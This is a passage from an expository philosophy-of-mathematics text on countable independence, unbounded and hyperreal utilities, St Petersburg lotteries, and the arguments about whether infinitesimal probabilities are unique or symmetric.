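A stronger axiom, countable independence, excludes this agent. It applies to any two sequences of lotteries, λ₁, λ₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, …, and any probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. If every λᵢ is at least as good as μᵢ, then the mixture p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … must be at least as good as p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + …. If, in addition, some λᵢ with pᵢ > 0 is better than μᵢ, the first mixture must be better.

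This axiom conflicts with unbounded real utilities. Suppose a real-valued utility with no upper bound represents an agent's preferences over finite lotteries. Choose an outcome x₀ with utility 0 and, for each n ≥ 1, an outcome xₙ with utility at least 2ⁿ. The St Petersburg lottery S yields xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ.

1. Let Sₙ be the lottery we get from S by replacing every outcome after xₙ with x₀. Its expected utility is at least (1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + … + (1/2ⁿ)·2ⁿ = n.
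2. By countable independence, S is better than Sₙ, because it replaces some outcomes with better ones and none with worse.
3. This holds for every n, so S is better than every outcome with a real utility, including all of its own possible outcomes.
4. Mixing x₁, x₂, … with weights 1/2, 1/4, … gives S. Mixing copies of S with the same weights also gives S. Since S is better than each xₙ, countable independence makes S better than itself.

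Giving S an infinite value doesn't help, because the argument uses only the agent's preferences.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how such preferences can lead to a loss. Lin values every extra dollar equally and holds a ticket that pays 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on toss n. Someone across town offers her $100 and a ticket to a second, independent game in exchange for hers. The trip costs only $50, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second game ended on the fourth toss, so the other ticket pays $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the result of the second game, so staying at home would have been better in every state. The agent on the grid lost money in a similar way, but Lin's probabilities are real and countably additive, so her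 loss comes from her utilities.

One reply is that Lin's choices at different times are like those of different people, each rational. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would equally undermine the usual arguments for independence with finitely many outcomes. They still have doubts about countable independence. Suppose Methuselah would give up a dollar for any positive chance, however small, of living n more years, provided n is large enough. This seems reasonable, but if no lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, his utilities are unbounded and he violates countable independence.

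### Russell's theorem

For preferences that satisfy the Archimedean axiom, countable independence is equivalent to having a bounded real-valued utility. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) gives the corresponding result without that axiom. The result uses sequences of real numbers whose positions are numbered by ordinals, so a sequence may continue after infinitely many terms. Every nonempty set of ordinals has a first member.

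By Russell's theorem, a complete and transitive preference over all countable lotteries on a set of outcomes satisfies countable independence if and only if it has the following representation. Each outcome has a sequence of real utilities between −1 and 1, and all the sequences have the same length. A lottery's value is the sequence of its expected utilities at each position, and the agent compares these sequences lexicographically.

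One direction has a short proof. Suppose every λᵢ is at least as good as μᵢ, and consider the first position where any pair with positive weight differs. In every such pair that differs there, λᵢ is higher, because the two agree at all earlier positions. The mixture of the λᵢ is therefore higher than the mixture of the μᵢ at that position and equal to it at all earlier ones. The bounds guarantee that the infinite sums converge.

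The other direction starts from Hausner's scaled differences between lotteries, which may now involve infinitely many outcomes. The size of a difference is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

1. Countable independence implies that if d₁, d₂, … are differences of size at most 1 and all are better than nothing, then every countable mixture of them is better than nothing.
2. No infinite sequence of such differences can at least double in value at every step. If one did, let w = d₁/2 + d₂/4 + d₃/8 + …. For each n, the 2ⁿ terms after the nth are each worth at least dₙ/2ⁿ, so together they are worth at least dₙ, and w is better than dₙ. Mixing the differences (w − dₙ)/2 with weights 1/2ⁿ should then give something better than nothing, but it gives (w − w)/2 = 0.
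3. Some difference e is therefore at least as good as every difference of size at most 1, since otherwise we could keep doubling. For each difference d, exactly one real number r makes d − re infinitely smaller than e. This r is the first coordinate of d, and it lies between −1 and 1 if d has size at most 1.
4. The differences whose first coordinate is 0 form a smaller space, and the same argument gives them a second coordinate. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about linear functions, extends this coordinate to all differences without increasing its bound. We repeat this until the only differences left are equivalent to nothing. After each endless run of steps, we continue with the differences whose coordinates so far are all 0.

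The first nonzero coordinate of any difference then has the correct sign. To get the sequence for a lottery λ, we fix a lottery λ₀ and halve the coordinates of λ − λ₀.

The theorem allows infinite differences in value, but every nonempty set of levels must have a most important one. Outcomes can therefore become infinitely less important without end, but not infinitely better. For example, an agent could give each day's happiness absolute priority over the next day's, but not over the previous day's. An agent who gives each Monday priority over later Mondays, each Tuesday priority over later Tuesdays, and all Mondays priority over all Tuesdays needs a sequence that continues after infinitely many terms.

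Russell and Isaacs also describe the restriction without using utilities. Y counts as at least twice as good as X, relative to a worse baseline Z, if an equal mixture of Y and Z is at least as good as X. Countable independence is equivalent to ordinary independence plus the condition that there is no infinite sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good, in this sense, as the one before.

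The condition has to cover lotteries, not just single outcomes. Let the outcomes be the pairs (x, 1/x) for 0 < x ≤ 1, and rank finite lotteries lexicographically by their expected pairs. No sequence of outcomes keeps doubling in value, because the first entry is bounded and takes priority. But we can mix (1/2ⁿ, 2ⁿ) with (1, 1) so that the expected first entry is always 1/2, which gives the expected pairs (1/2, 2), (1/2, 3), (1/2, 5), (1/2, 9), and so on. Each lottery's gain over the first is more than twice the previous lottery's gain.

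### Why hyperreal values don't guarantee countable independence

A hyperreal-valued representation does not automatically respect countable mixtures. We would like the value of p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … to be the sum of the pᵢU(λᵢ), but such infinite sums usually don't exist in the hyperreals. The representation theorems don't provide a rule for valuing countable mixtures. Pruss, for example, combines representations of spaces that contain only the finite mixtures of finitely many options. If G is one of those options, the proof treats it as an additional option, whose value need not depend on the values of x₁, x₂, …. Herzberg's theorem extends by transfer only to internal mixtures, not to ordinary countable ones.

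Whether countable independence holds is therefore a fact about the preferences. If it holds, we can turn Russell's sequences into power series in a Hahn field by making the utility at position β the coefficient of ε^β. We can then value a countable mixture by averaging each coefficient separately, which gives the correct ranking because the coefficients are bounded real numbers.

### Three gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities

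So far a lottery has consisted only of outcomes and their probabilities. Unbounded payoffs also cause a problem for this way of describing options. The following example is from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, with the payoffs halved. Someone tosses one fair coin until it lands heads and then tosses a second fair coin once.

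| Gamble | Second coin | First head on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | either | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| X₁ | heads | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2ⁿ |
| X₁ | tails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | tails | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2ⁿ |

Each gamble pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. As lotteries they are identical. But in every state,

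X₁ + X₂ = 2ⁿ + 1 = 2W + 1.

X₁ + X₂ always pays exactly 1 more than 2W, so a linear expectation E that gives a sure gain of 1 the value 1 must satisfy E(X₁) + E(X₂) = 2E(W) + 1. If all three gambles had the same value v, then 2v would equal 2v + 1, which is impossible in any ordered field, so the agent can't be indifferent between all three. Even uniform dominance, the weakest dominance condition, rules out this indifference, because the extra payoff is the same in every outcome.

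Infinite hyperreal values can represent this difference. Given that the first head comes within k tosses, X₁ and X₂ have equal expected values by symmetry, so each exceeds that of W by exactly 1/2. Taking the classes of the sequences of these values as k increases gives W an infinite value v, and X₁ and X₂ the value v + 1/2. A gamble's value then depends on how its payoffs are arranged across the states as well as on their probabilities.

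Gambles with a finite expected value can cause the same problem. Let Y pay n dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Its expected value is $2, but de Finetti's theory also allows an agent to price Y at 2 + b dollars for a positive b, because no finite combination of trades in Y and bounded gambles then guarantees a loss. Toss a second fair coin, and let Y₁ pay n + 1 dollars if it lands heads and 1 dollar if it lands tails. Let Y₂ do the reverse. Y, Y₁ and Y₂ have the same payoffs with the same probabilities, but Y₁ + Y₂ = Y + 2. If all three were worth 2 + b, then 4 + 2b would equal 4 + b, which is impossible when b is positive.

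Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two axioms that might exclude these cases. The Archimedean axiom excludes the infinite value of W but allows the extra b. The second axiom requires the value of a nonnegative gamble to be the limit of the values of its truncated versions, which excludes b but still allows W to have infinite value. Russell and Isaacs avoid the conflict over W, X₁ and X₂ because countable independence excludes unbounded real utilities.

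### Ord's hyperreal expected values

*Evaluating the Infinite*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, keeps unbounded utilities. To value a lottery whose payoffs are positive whole numbers, Ord multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the products for payoffs up to N. The lottery's value is the equivalence class of the sequence of these sums for N = 1, 2, 3, …. In the game that pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, each possible payoff contributes 1, so the sum up to N is ⌊log₂ N⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The game is therefore worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω.

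This value is linear in the probabilities, so a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. For a fixed ultrafilter, Ord's agent therefore satisfies ordinary independence, but the St Petersburg argument shows that it violates countable independence. Lotteries with finite payoffs can also have values on the order of ω^(1/2), ω^(2/3), ω^(3/4), and so on. Any positive real probability of playing a later lottery in this sequence is better than playing an earlier one for certain, and Russell's theorem rules out such an endless sequence.

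The game's value depends on the order of summation. Adding contributions by the number of tosses instead of by payoff gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. Some comparisons also depend on the ultrafilter. Suppose a second game pays 4ᵐ with probability 2/4ᵐ for each positive integer m, 3 with probability 1/6, and nothing otherwise. The second game is worth 1/2 more than the first if ⌊log₂ ω⌋ is even and 1/2 less if ⌊log₂ ω⌋ is odd. Ord accepts only comparisons that hold under every ultrafilter and treats this one as indeterminate. The resulting ranking is incomplete, and choosing one ultrafilter to complete it would be arbitrary.

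Ord also accepts that any positive real chance of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, is better than every finite outcome. He notes that very large finite values raise similar worries, and suggests that the solution may be to limit what morality demands rather than to change the values.

Sure outcomes raise another problem. If the St Petersburg game is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, the agent should be indifferent between playing it and getting an outcome with that value for certain. But the game always pays a finite amount, so an agent who gives up the sure outcome to play is certain to regret it. Any finite value for the game would be too low, because some truncated version of the game is worth more. One could say that no sure outcome has a value between the finite numbers and the real multiples of ω. Ord is reluctant to say this, because an endless future with one unit of happiness at each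 square-numbered time has a value of about √ω. His best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every outcome it might yield.

The method also fails to double a gamble's value when its payoffs are doubled. For the gamble W, each payoff contributes 1/2, and ⌊log₂ ω⌋ + 1 of the payoffs are at most ω, so its value is (⌊log₂ ω⌋ + 1)/2. But 2W pays 2, 4, 8, … and is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is 1 less than twice the value of W. Ord suggests arranging the states from worst to best and summing over probability instead, in the hope of making the value linear in both utilities and probabilities. If we stop this sum at probability 1 − 1/ω, doubling the payoffs does double the value. But the value still depends only on the payoffs and their probabilities, so W, X₁ and X₂ all get the same value, and the value can't be additive. It also stops being linear in the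 probabilities, since a half chance of playing the St Petersburg game is now worth exactly 1/2 less than half the value of playing for certain.

### Is there a von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for hyperreals?

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked Ord why we should calculate expected values at all if we reject one of the axioms that justify them, and whether a hyperreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem exists. Ord thought some version of the theorem would still hold with hyperreal utilities. He considered the Archimedean axiom obviously false for infinite values, but wasn't sure what part it plays in justifying expected values.

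Such a theorem does exist for finite mixtures, as the results of Hausner and Herzberg show. Chen and Rubio prove one for surreal utilities in *Surreal Decisions*. But these theorems don't justify Ord's rule for infinite lotteries, since they don't specify how to add up infinitely many contributions or in what order.

Another participant suggested that dropping the Archimedean axiom leads to lexicographic sequences of real utilities indexed by ordinals, and that an infinite version of independence makes those utilities bounded. The claim about boundedness agrees with Russell's theorem. The claim about ordinals needs correcting, because ordinary independence allows infinitely many levels of ever greater importance, and ordinals can't index these from most to least important. The participant also pointed out that bounded utilities rule out St Petersburg lotteries and the view that one should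 maximise the expected total of an unbounded good.

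## Do preferences or symmetry determine the infinitesimal values?

Ord leaves some games unranked because different ultrafilters rank them differently. But even when an agent ranks every gamble, many different probabilities with infinitesimal values represent the same preferences. Savage's theorem, by contrast, gives an agent exactly one probability, which is why we can treat that probability as the agent's beliefs. Some natural symmetries can't help us choose among the infinitesimal values, because they allow no value except zero.

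### Stretching the infinitesimals

Let E be an expectation on bounded gambles. The value of a bounded gamble f is finite, so we can write it as r + δ, where r is its standard part and δ is zero or infinitesimal. For any positive real number c, let

E_c(f) = r + cδ.

E_c gives the sure gain the value 1, and it is linear because standard parts respect sums and real multiples. It also ranks all gambles as E does. The difference E(f) − E(g) has the form s + η, where s is its standard part and η is infinitesimal, so E_c(f) − E_c(g) is s + cη. If s is not zero, it determines the sign of both differences. If s is zero, the differences are η and cη, which have the same sign.

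The two agents therefore have the same preferences but different probabilities. With c = 2, each ticket in the integer lottery has probability 2ε instead of ε, and ticket 1 loses with probability 1 − 2ε instead of 1 − ε. A $1000 prize on ticket 7 is worth 1000ε to one agent and 2000ε to the other, but both prefer it to nothing and prefer any positive real sum to it.

Pruss uses this construction to prove that every regular probability with infinitesimal values has alternatives that represent the same preferences. Which of two events is more likely given a third also stays the same. Conditional probabilities change by at most an infinitesimal, and they don't change at all if the condition has infinitesimal probability. For example, ticket 1 still has probability 2ε/6ε = 1/3 given that the winner is 1, 2 or 3.

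The preferences determine the values only up to a map that fixes 1 and preserves order, sums and real multiples. If E and E′ represent the same preferences, two gambles have equal values under E exactly when they have equal values under E′. We can therefore map each value E(f) to E′(f), and this map has those properties. Conversely, applying any map with those properties to E gives another representation of the same preferences. For example, if the values include several orders of magnitude, such as 1, ε and ε², we can multiply each infinitesimal order by a different positive factor.

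As with Myerson's table, preferences between bets with different real stakes still determine the ratio of any two probabilities up to an infinitesimal, if the ratio is finite.

### Can a belief have one particular infinitesimal value?

In 2003 Alan Hájek tentatively argued that no particular hyperreal number can be an agent's degree of belief, and in 2014 Easwaran argued this more firmly. The usual hyperreal fields depend on a free ultrafilter, which no one can specify, so we can't say which field we mean, let alone which number in it.

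Easwaran also argues from the physical basis of belief. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, quote the premise that all physical quantities "can be entirely parametrized using the standard real numbers". If degrees of belief depend only on physical facts, hyperreal degrees of belief require a function from real-valued quantities to hyperreals, and we can't prove that such a function exists without the axiom of choice.

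Pruss agrees with the conclusion, but *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* quotes him as calling the argument about specifying a field "unsuccessful". Kanovei and Shelah defined a particular hyperreal field, and for some infinite sizes there is, up to isomorphism, only one hyperreal field that is as rich as its size allows. Pruss adds that, for all we know, we may be able to specify particular infinitesimals too.

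The stretching argument still applies, because it does not depend on how we obtain the field. The field of rational functions is built without an ultrafilter, and ε has a simple definition in it. Yet the agent's preferences give no reason to choose ε rather than 2ε as the probability of a ticket. Choosing the smallest suitable field does not help, since every field that contains ε also contains 2ε.

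A defender can compare this with utility, whose zero and unit are also conventional. On this view, the agent's beliefs are what all the equivalent probabilities have in common. That is enough to represent preferences, but it gives up the idea that an agent believes something to degree ε, because ε and 2ε then describe the same belief.

### Does independence fix the values?

Requiring some events to be independent rules out simple stretching. Suppose two machines fail independently, each with probability ε, so both fail with probability ε². Stretching by a factor of c changes these probabilities to cε and cε². For the failures to remain independent, the joint probability must be c²ε², so c must be 1.

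But if all the probabilities are rational functions of ε, we can change the values another way, by substituting 2ε for ε everywhere. Each machine then fails with probability 2ε, and both fail with probability 4ε², so the failures are still independent. The substitution also preserves order, because a rational function f(ε) is positive for all sufficiently small positive ε exactly when f(2ε) is. So the new probabilities represent the same preferences as the old ones.

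Pruss's second theorem extends this to certain very rich hyperreal fields. If z is a number in such a field but not a real number, some automorphism moves z and leaves every real number in place. (An automorphism maps the field onto itself and preserves sums, products and, here, order.) Applying this automorphism to every probability preserves the agent's preferences and all independence relations, but changes the probability of any event that had probability z. The only automorphism of the real numbers is the one that leaves every number in place.

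Independence therefore constrains how infinitesimal probabilities relate to one another without determining any of their values. It also requires information that preferences may not provide, as Halpern's example of the two trembling players showed.

### Measuring beliefs against infinitesimal chances

Hammond obtains a unique probability by having the agent also compare roulette lotteries, whose chances can be infinitesimal. If the agent finds a bet that pays $1 when a coin lands on its edge exactly as good as a 3ε chance of $1 from the roulette wheel, then the edge has probability 3ε, not 6ε.

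Hammond assumes finitely many states and fixes an ordered field in advance. Lotteries can have any probabilities in that field, and the agent ranks all acts that use these lotteries.

1. The ranking is complete and transitive, and independence holds for mixtures with any weights in the field.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C, with a weight in the field, is exactly as good as B.
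3. The agent does not care whether the roulette wheel spins before or after the state becomes known.
4. The agent ranks lotteries the same way in every state.
5. Within a state, the ordinary Archimedean axiom holds for lotteries with real chances.

Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, there is then exactly one probability, and it is positive in every state. There is also a real-valued utility function, which is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

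The second axiom supplies the matching lottery that measures each probability, and Hammond calls it "questionable". To justify it, he uses a small field, the field of Laurent series, whose finite members have the form a₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε² + …. He rejects the ultrafilter construction for decision theory because it can make very sparse sets large. For example, if we group the positive integers by their remainder on division by a million, exactly one of the million groups is large.

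In this field, the agent's choices reveal a probability one coefficient at a time, like the digits of a decimal. Suppose the coin has probability 3ε + ε² of landing on its edge, and the agent compares a bet that pays $1 if it does with roulette bets that pay $1 with various probabilities.

1. Every positive real chance is better than the bet on the edge, so a₀ = 0.
2. A chance aε is better than the bet if a > 3 and worse if a < 3, so a₁ = 3.
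3. A chance 3ε + bε² is better if b > 1 and worse if b < 1, so a₂ = 1.

Two weaker axioms can now replace the second one. The first ensures that there is always a next coefficient. Once the agent's choices have settled the coefficient of εᵐ, some real multiple of εᵐ⁺¹ must make the roulette lottery better than the bet, and another must make it worse. The other axiom requires a form of continuity. If a sequence of weights converges and every mixture with those weights is at least as good as B, the mixture with the limiting weight must be too, and likewise for "at most as good". The sums a₀, a₀ + a₁ε, a₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε², … always converge in this field, and the agent is indifferent between the lottery and the bet at their limit.

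These axioms exclude some coherent agents. If an agent gives the edge probability √ε, every real multiple of ε is too small to match the bet and every positive real probability is too large, so the coefficient of ε never gets a value. An agent who considers the edge less likely than every power of ε also violates the axioms, because no power of ε is small enough to match it.

Even for the agents it covers, the theorem determines unique probabilities only relative to the roulette wheel. If we substitute 2ε for ε in both the agent's probabilities and the wheel's chances, all the comparisons stay the same. Hammond's method measures infinitesimal beliefs against infinitesimal chances, but it gives no way to recognise a wheel whose chance is ε rather than 2ε.

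### When the ultrafilter decides a preference

Unlike stretching, which changes the numbers but never a choice, changing the ultrafilter can change what an agent chooses. Suppose an agent calculates the probabilities in the integer lottery from initial segments, and can choose between a bet that pays $1 if an even ticket wins and one that pays $1 if an odd ticket wins. Under some ultrafilters, the two bets are equally good. Under others, the agent prefers the bet on odd tickets because an odd ticket is more likely to win by ε.

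We can also make the agent prefer the even tickets. Every finite set of tickets is contained in some set of the form {1, 2, …, 2n, 2n + 2}, so we can choose a fine ultrafilter that makes these sets a large collection. Each contains one more even ticket than odd tickets. The lottery is described only as fair, which is compatible with all three preferences.

Wenmackers and Leon Horsten had responded to a worry about arbitrariness by saying that another ultrafilter would change the probabilities in their lottery only by infinitesimals. Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, points out that some sets of tickets, such as the earlier event made of blocks between factorials, have far more indeterminate probabilities than the even numbers do. An agent using one ultrafilter would pay 99 cents for a $1 bet on this event, while an agent using another would refuse to pay one cent.

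Symmetry might determine the infinitesimal values, since the labels on the tickets should not affect a fair lottery. We can test this by relabelling the tickets in two ways.

- Swap 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. This exchanges the odd and even tickets, so symmetry requires P(even) = P(odd).
- Leave 1 in place, send each even number n to n + 1, and send each odd number n from 3 onwards to n − 1. This turns the even tickets into the odd tickets other than 1, so symmetry requires P(even) = P(odd) − P(1).

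Together these give P(1) = 0, so no regular probability respects both relabellings.

Even without regularity, no finitely additive probability on the integers can stay the same under every relabelling. Suppose one did. The four classes of integers that leave the same remainder on division by 4 are interchangeable, so each would have probability 1/4. The even numbers make up two of these classes, so they would have probability 1/2. But some relabelling turns the even numbers into the multiples of 4, which make up only one class, so the even numbers would also need to have probability 1/4, which is a contradiction.

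### An endless run of heads

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against infinitesimal probabilities using a weaker symmetry. In his example, a fair coin is tossed once a second forever. H₁ is the event that every toss lands heads, and H₂ is the event that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. The first toss is fair and independent of the rest, so P(H₁) = ½·P(H₂).
2. H₂ is exactly like H₁ except that it starts a second later, so P(H₂) = P(H₁).
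3. It follows that P(H₁) = ½·P(H₁), so P(H₁) = 0.

The argument works in every ordered field. Parker (2019), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, defends the second step from the premises that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places, and that the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on local circumstances. Two events that differ only in when they happen must then have the same chance. Parker extends this to beliefs using David Lewis's principle that our degrees of belief should match the chances we know.

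The conflict arises even without infinitesimals. H₂ occurs whenever H₁ does, and also when the first toss lands tails and all the others land heads. A bet on H₂ therefore weakly dominates an equal bet on H₁, so an agent who respects weak dominance must prefer the bet on H₂, while one who treats the two runs alike must be indifferent. No way of representing preferences can satisfy both demands, so the main question is whether to give up weak dominance or the symmetry.

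Colin Howson replied in 2017 that the two events differ because, as sets of possible sequences, H₁ has one member and H₂ has two. The ultrafilter construction counts them the same way, giving them the probabilities 1/N and 2/N. Parker answers that Williamson was comparing physical events, in which each toss of one run corresponds to a toss of the other. Splitting H₂ according to the first toss is like splitting a lottery win according to whether the winner has tuna for lunch. Parker is right about what Williamson meant, so Howson's count explains how a regular probability violates the second step but does not give an independent reason to reject that step.

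Benci and colleagues see a confusion between two ways of numbering the tosses. H₁ has probability 1/N if we number them from the start of H₁, and H₂ has probability 1/N if we number them from the start of H₂. On their view, the first step uses a single numbering, while the second compares values from different numberings.

Parker grants that equal values under two numberings don't imply equal values under one. But the second step relies on the runs' physical similarity, which is a reason to give them the same probability under any one numbering. Parker also admits that a defender of regularity can deny one of the premises about physics. Both denials are conceivable, though Parker thinks both have serious drawbacks.

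### Symmetries that a regular probability can keep

A related argument uses a single throw of a dart instead of an endless series of tosses. Suppose the throw selects a point on a circle. Mark a point p, then the points one radian further round, two radians further, and so on. No two of these points coincide, because no positive whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the set of marked points by one radian gives the same set without p. If rotation does not change probabilities, p must have probability zero.

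*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* finds that regular probabilities are not invariant under such rigid motions, even for simple, bounded, countable sets of outcomes. Parker concedes that real dart throws are presumably not perfectly symmetric, and that no one has yet given an uncontroversially realistic example of this kind.

A regular probability can still give an event the same value after rotation by any rational fraction of a turn. For each m, we can require that the finite sets of points left unchanged by rotation by 1/m! of a turn form a large collection. Every finite set of points lies inside such a set, so a suitable fine ultrafilter exists. An event and its rotated copy then have the same probability because they contain equally many points of each finite set that the rotation leaves unchanged. Rotation by one radian is different because repeating it never returns a point to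 its starting position, so it can move a set strictly inside itself.

Benci and colleagues constructed a symmetry argument in order to refute it, and Parker also finds a gap in it. In the argument, removing one ticket from an infinite urn leaves an urn that looks the same, yet each remaining ticket's probability seems to rise from 1/N to 1/(N − 1). Parker replies that the removal need not affect any particular ticket. The remaining tickets together must become more likely to include the winner, but without countable additivity this does not imply that any one of them becomes more likely to win.

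### Internal and external probabilities

Emanuele Bottazzi and Mikhail Katz defend hyperreal probabilities against both Williamson and Pruss. In *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, they reject Williamson's second step by using a hyperfinite series of K tosses, where K is an infinite hypernatural. H₁ then has probability 2^(−K). H₂ is a run of only K − 1 tosses, so it has probability 2^(−(K−1)) and the two events are no longer alike. They argue that a sequence numbered by the ordinary positive integers is itself an idealisation of physical time, which may end.

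This answers Williamson only if we may change his example. His coin is tossed once for each ordinary positive integer, so there is no last toss. Pruss similarly objects that the set {1, 2, …, K} is uncountable, while the agent he considers faces only countably many future days. Bottazzi and Katz reply that in the 1930s Thoralf Skolem constructed countable extensions of the whole numbers, in which an infinite number has only countably many predecessors. But the field they build from such an extension is also countable, so it does not contain all the real numbers. A series of K tosses also still has a last toss.

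*Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* doesn't dispute the theorems behind the stretching argument, but argues that Pruss's alternative probabilities are external, so the transfer principle does not apply to them. The fair lottery on {1, 2, …, ω} shows why they are external. Stretching gives each ticket the probability cε, where ε = 1/ω, and the whole lottery the probability 1. If the stretched probability were internal, hyperfinite additivity would give the whole lottery the probability ω·cε = c. So c would have to be 1, and the only internal probability under which all tickets are equally likely gives each of them 1/ω.

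This makes the value unique for a fair lottery on a given hyperfinite set. But we can't tell from an agent's preferences over gambles with real payoffs whether the probability behind them is internal. As with the earlier coin, only infinite or infinitesimal payoffs could distinguish ε from cε. Bottazzi and Katz, like Hammond, get uniqueness by going beyond ordinary gambles.

Requiring internality also rules out no probabilities when there are finitely many states, because every hyperreal-valued probability on a finite set is internal. For an infinite process, we first have to choose the hyperfinite set. A spinner with ω equally likely positions gives each position probability 1/ω, while one with 2ω positions gives each 1/(2ω).

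In their 2025 paper, Bottazzi and Katz accept this kind of freedom. They show that no selection of the usual assumptions about a fair spinner determines a unique model, whether its probabilities are real or hyperreal, and argue that different models can capture different aspects of the same process. They would give up invariance under some rotations to keep regularity. Pruss would instead keep the symmetries, and grants that this means giving up regularity and leaving some sets of outcomes without a probability. Real-valued probabilities on the circle are then invariant under all rotations, and those for infinitely many coin tosses under all permutations of the coins.

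Hyperreal models can differ from one another more than real-valued models can. For real-valued probabilities, rotation invariance determines the probability of every arc of the circle, since n equal arcs that together make up the circle must each have probability 1/n. Real-valued models can therefore disagree only about more complicated sets, while hyperreal models can disagree even about the probability of a single point.
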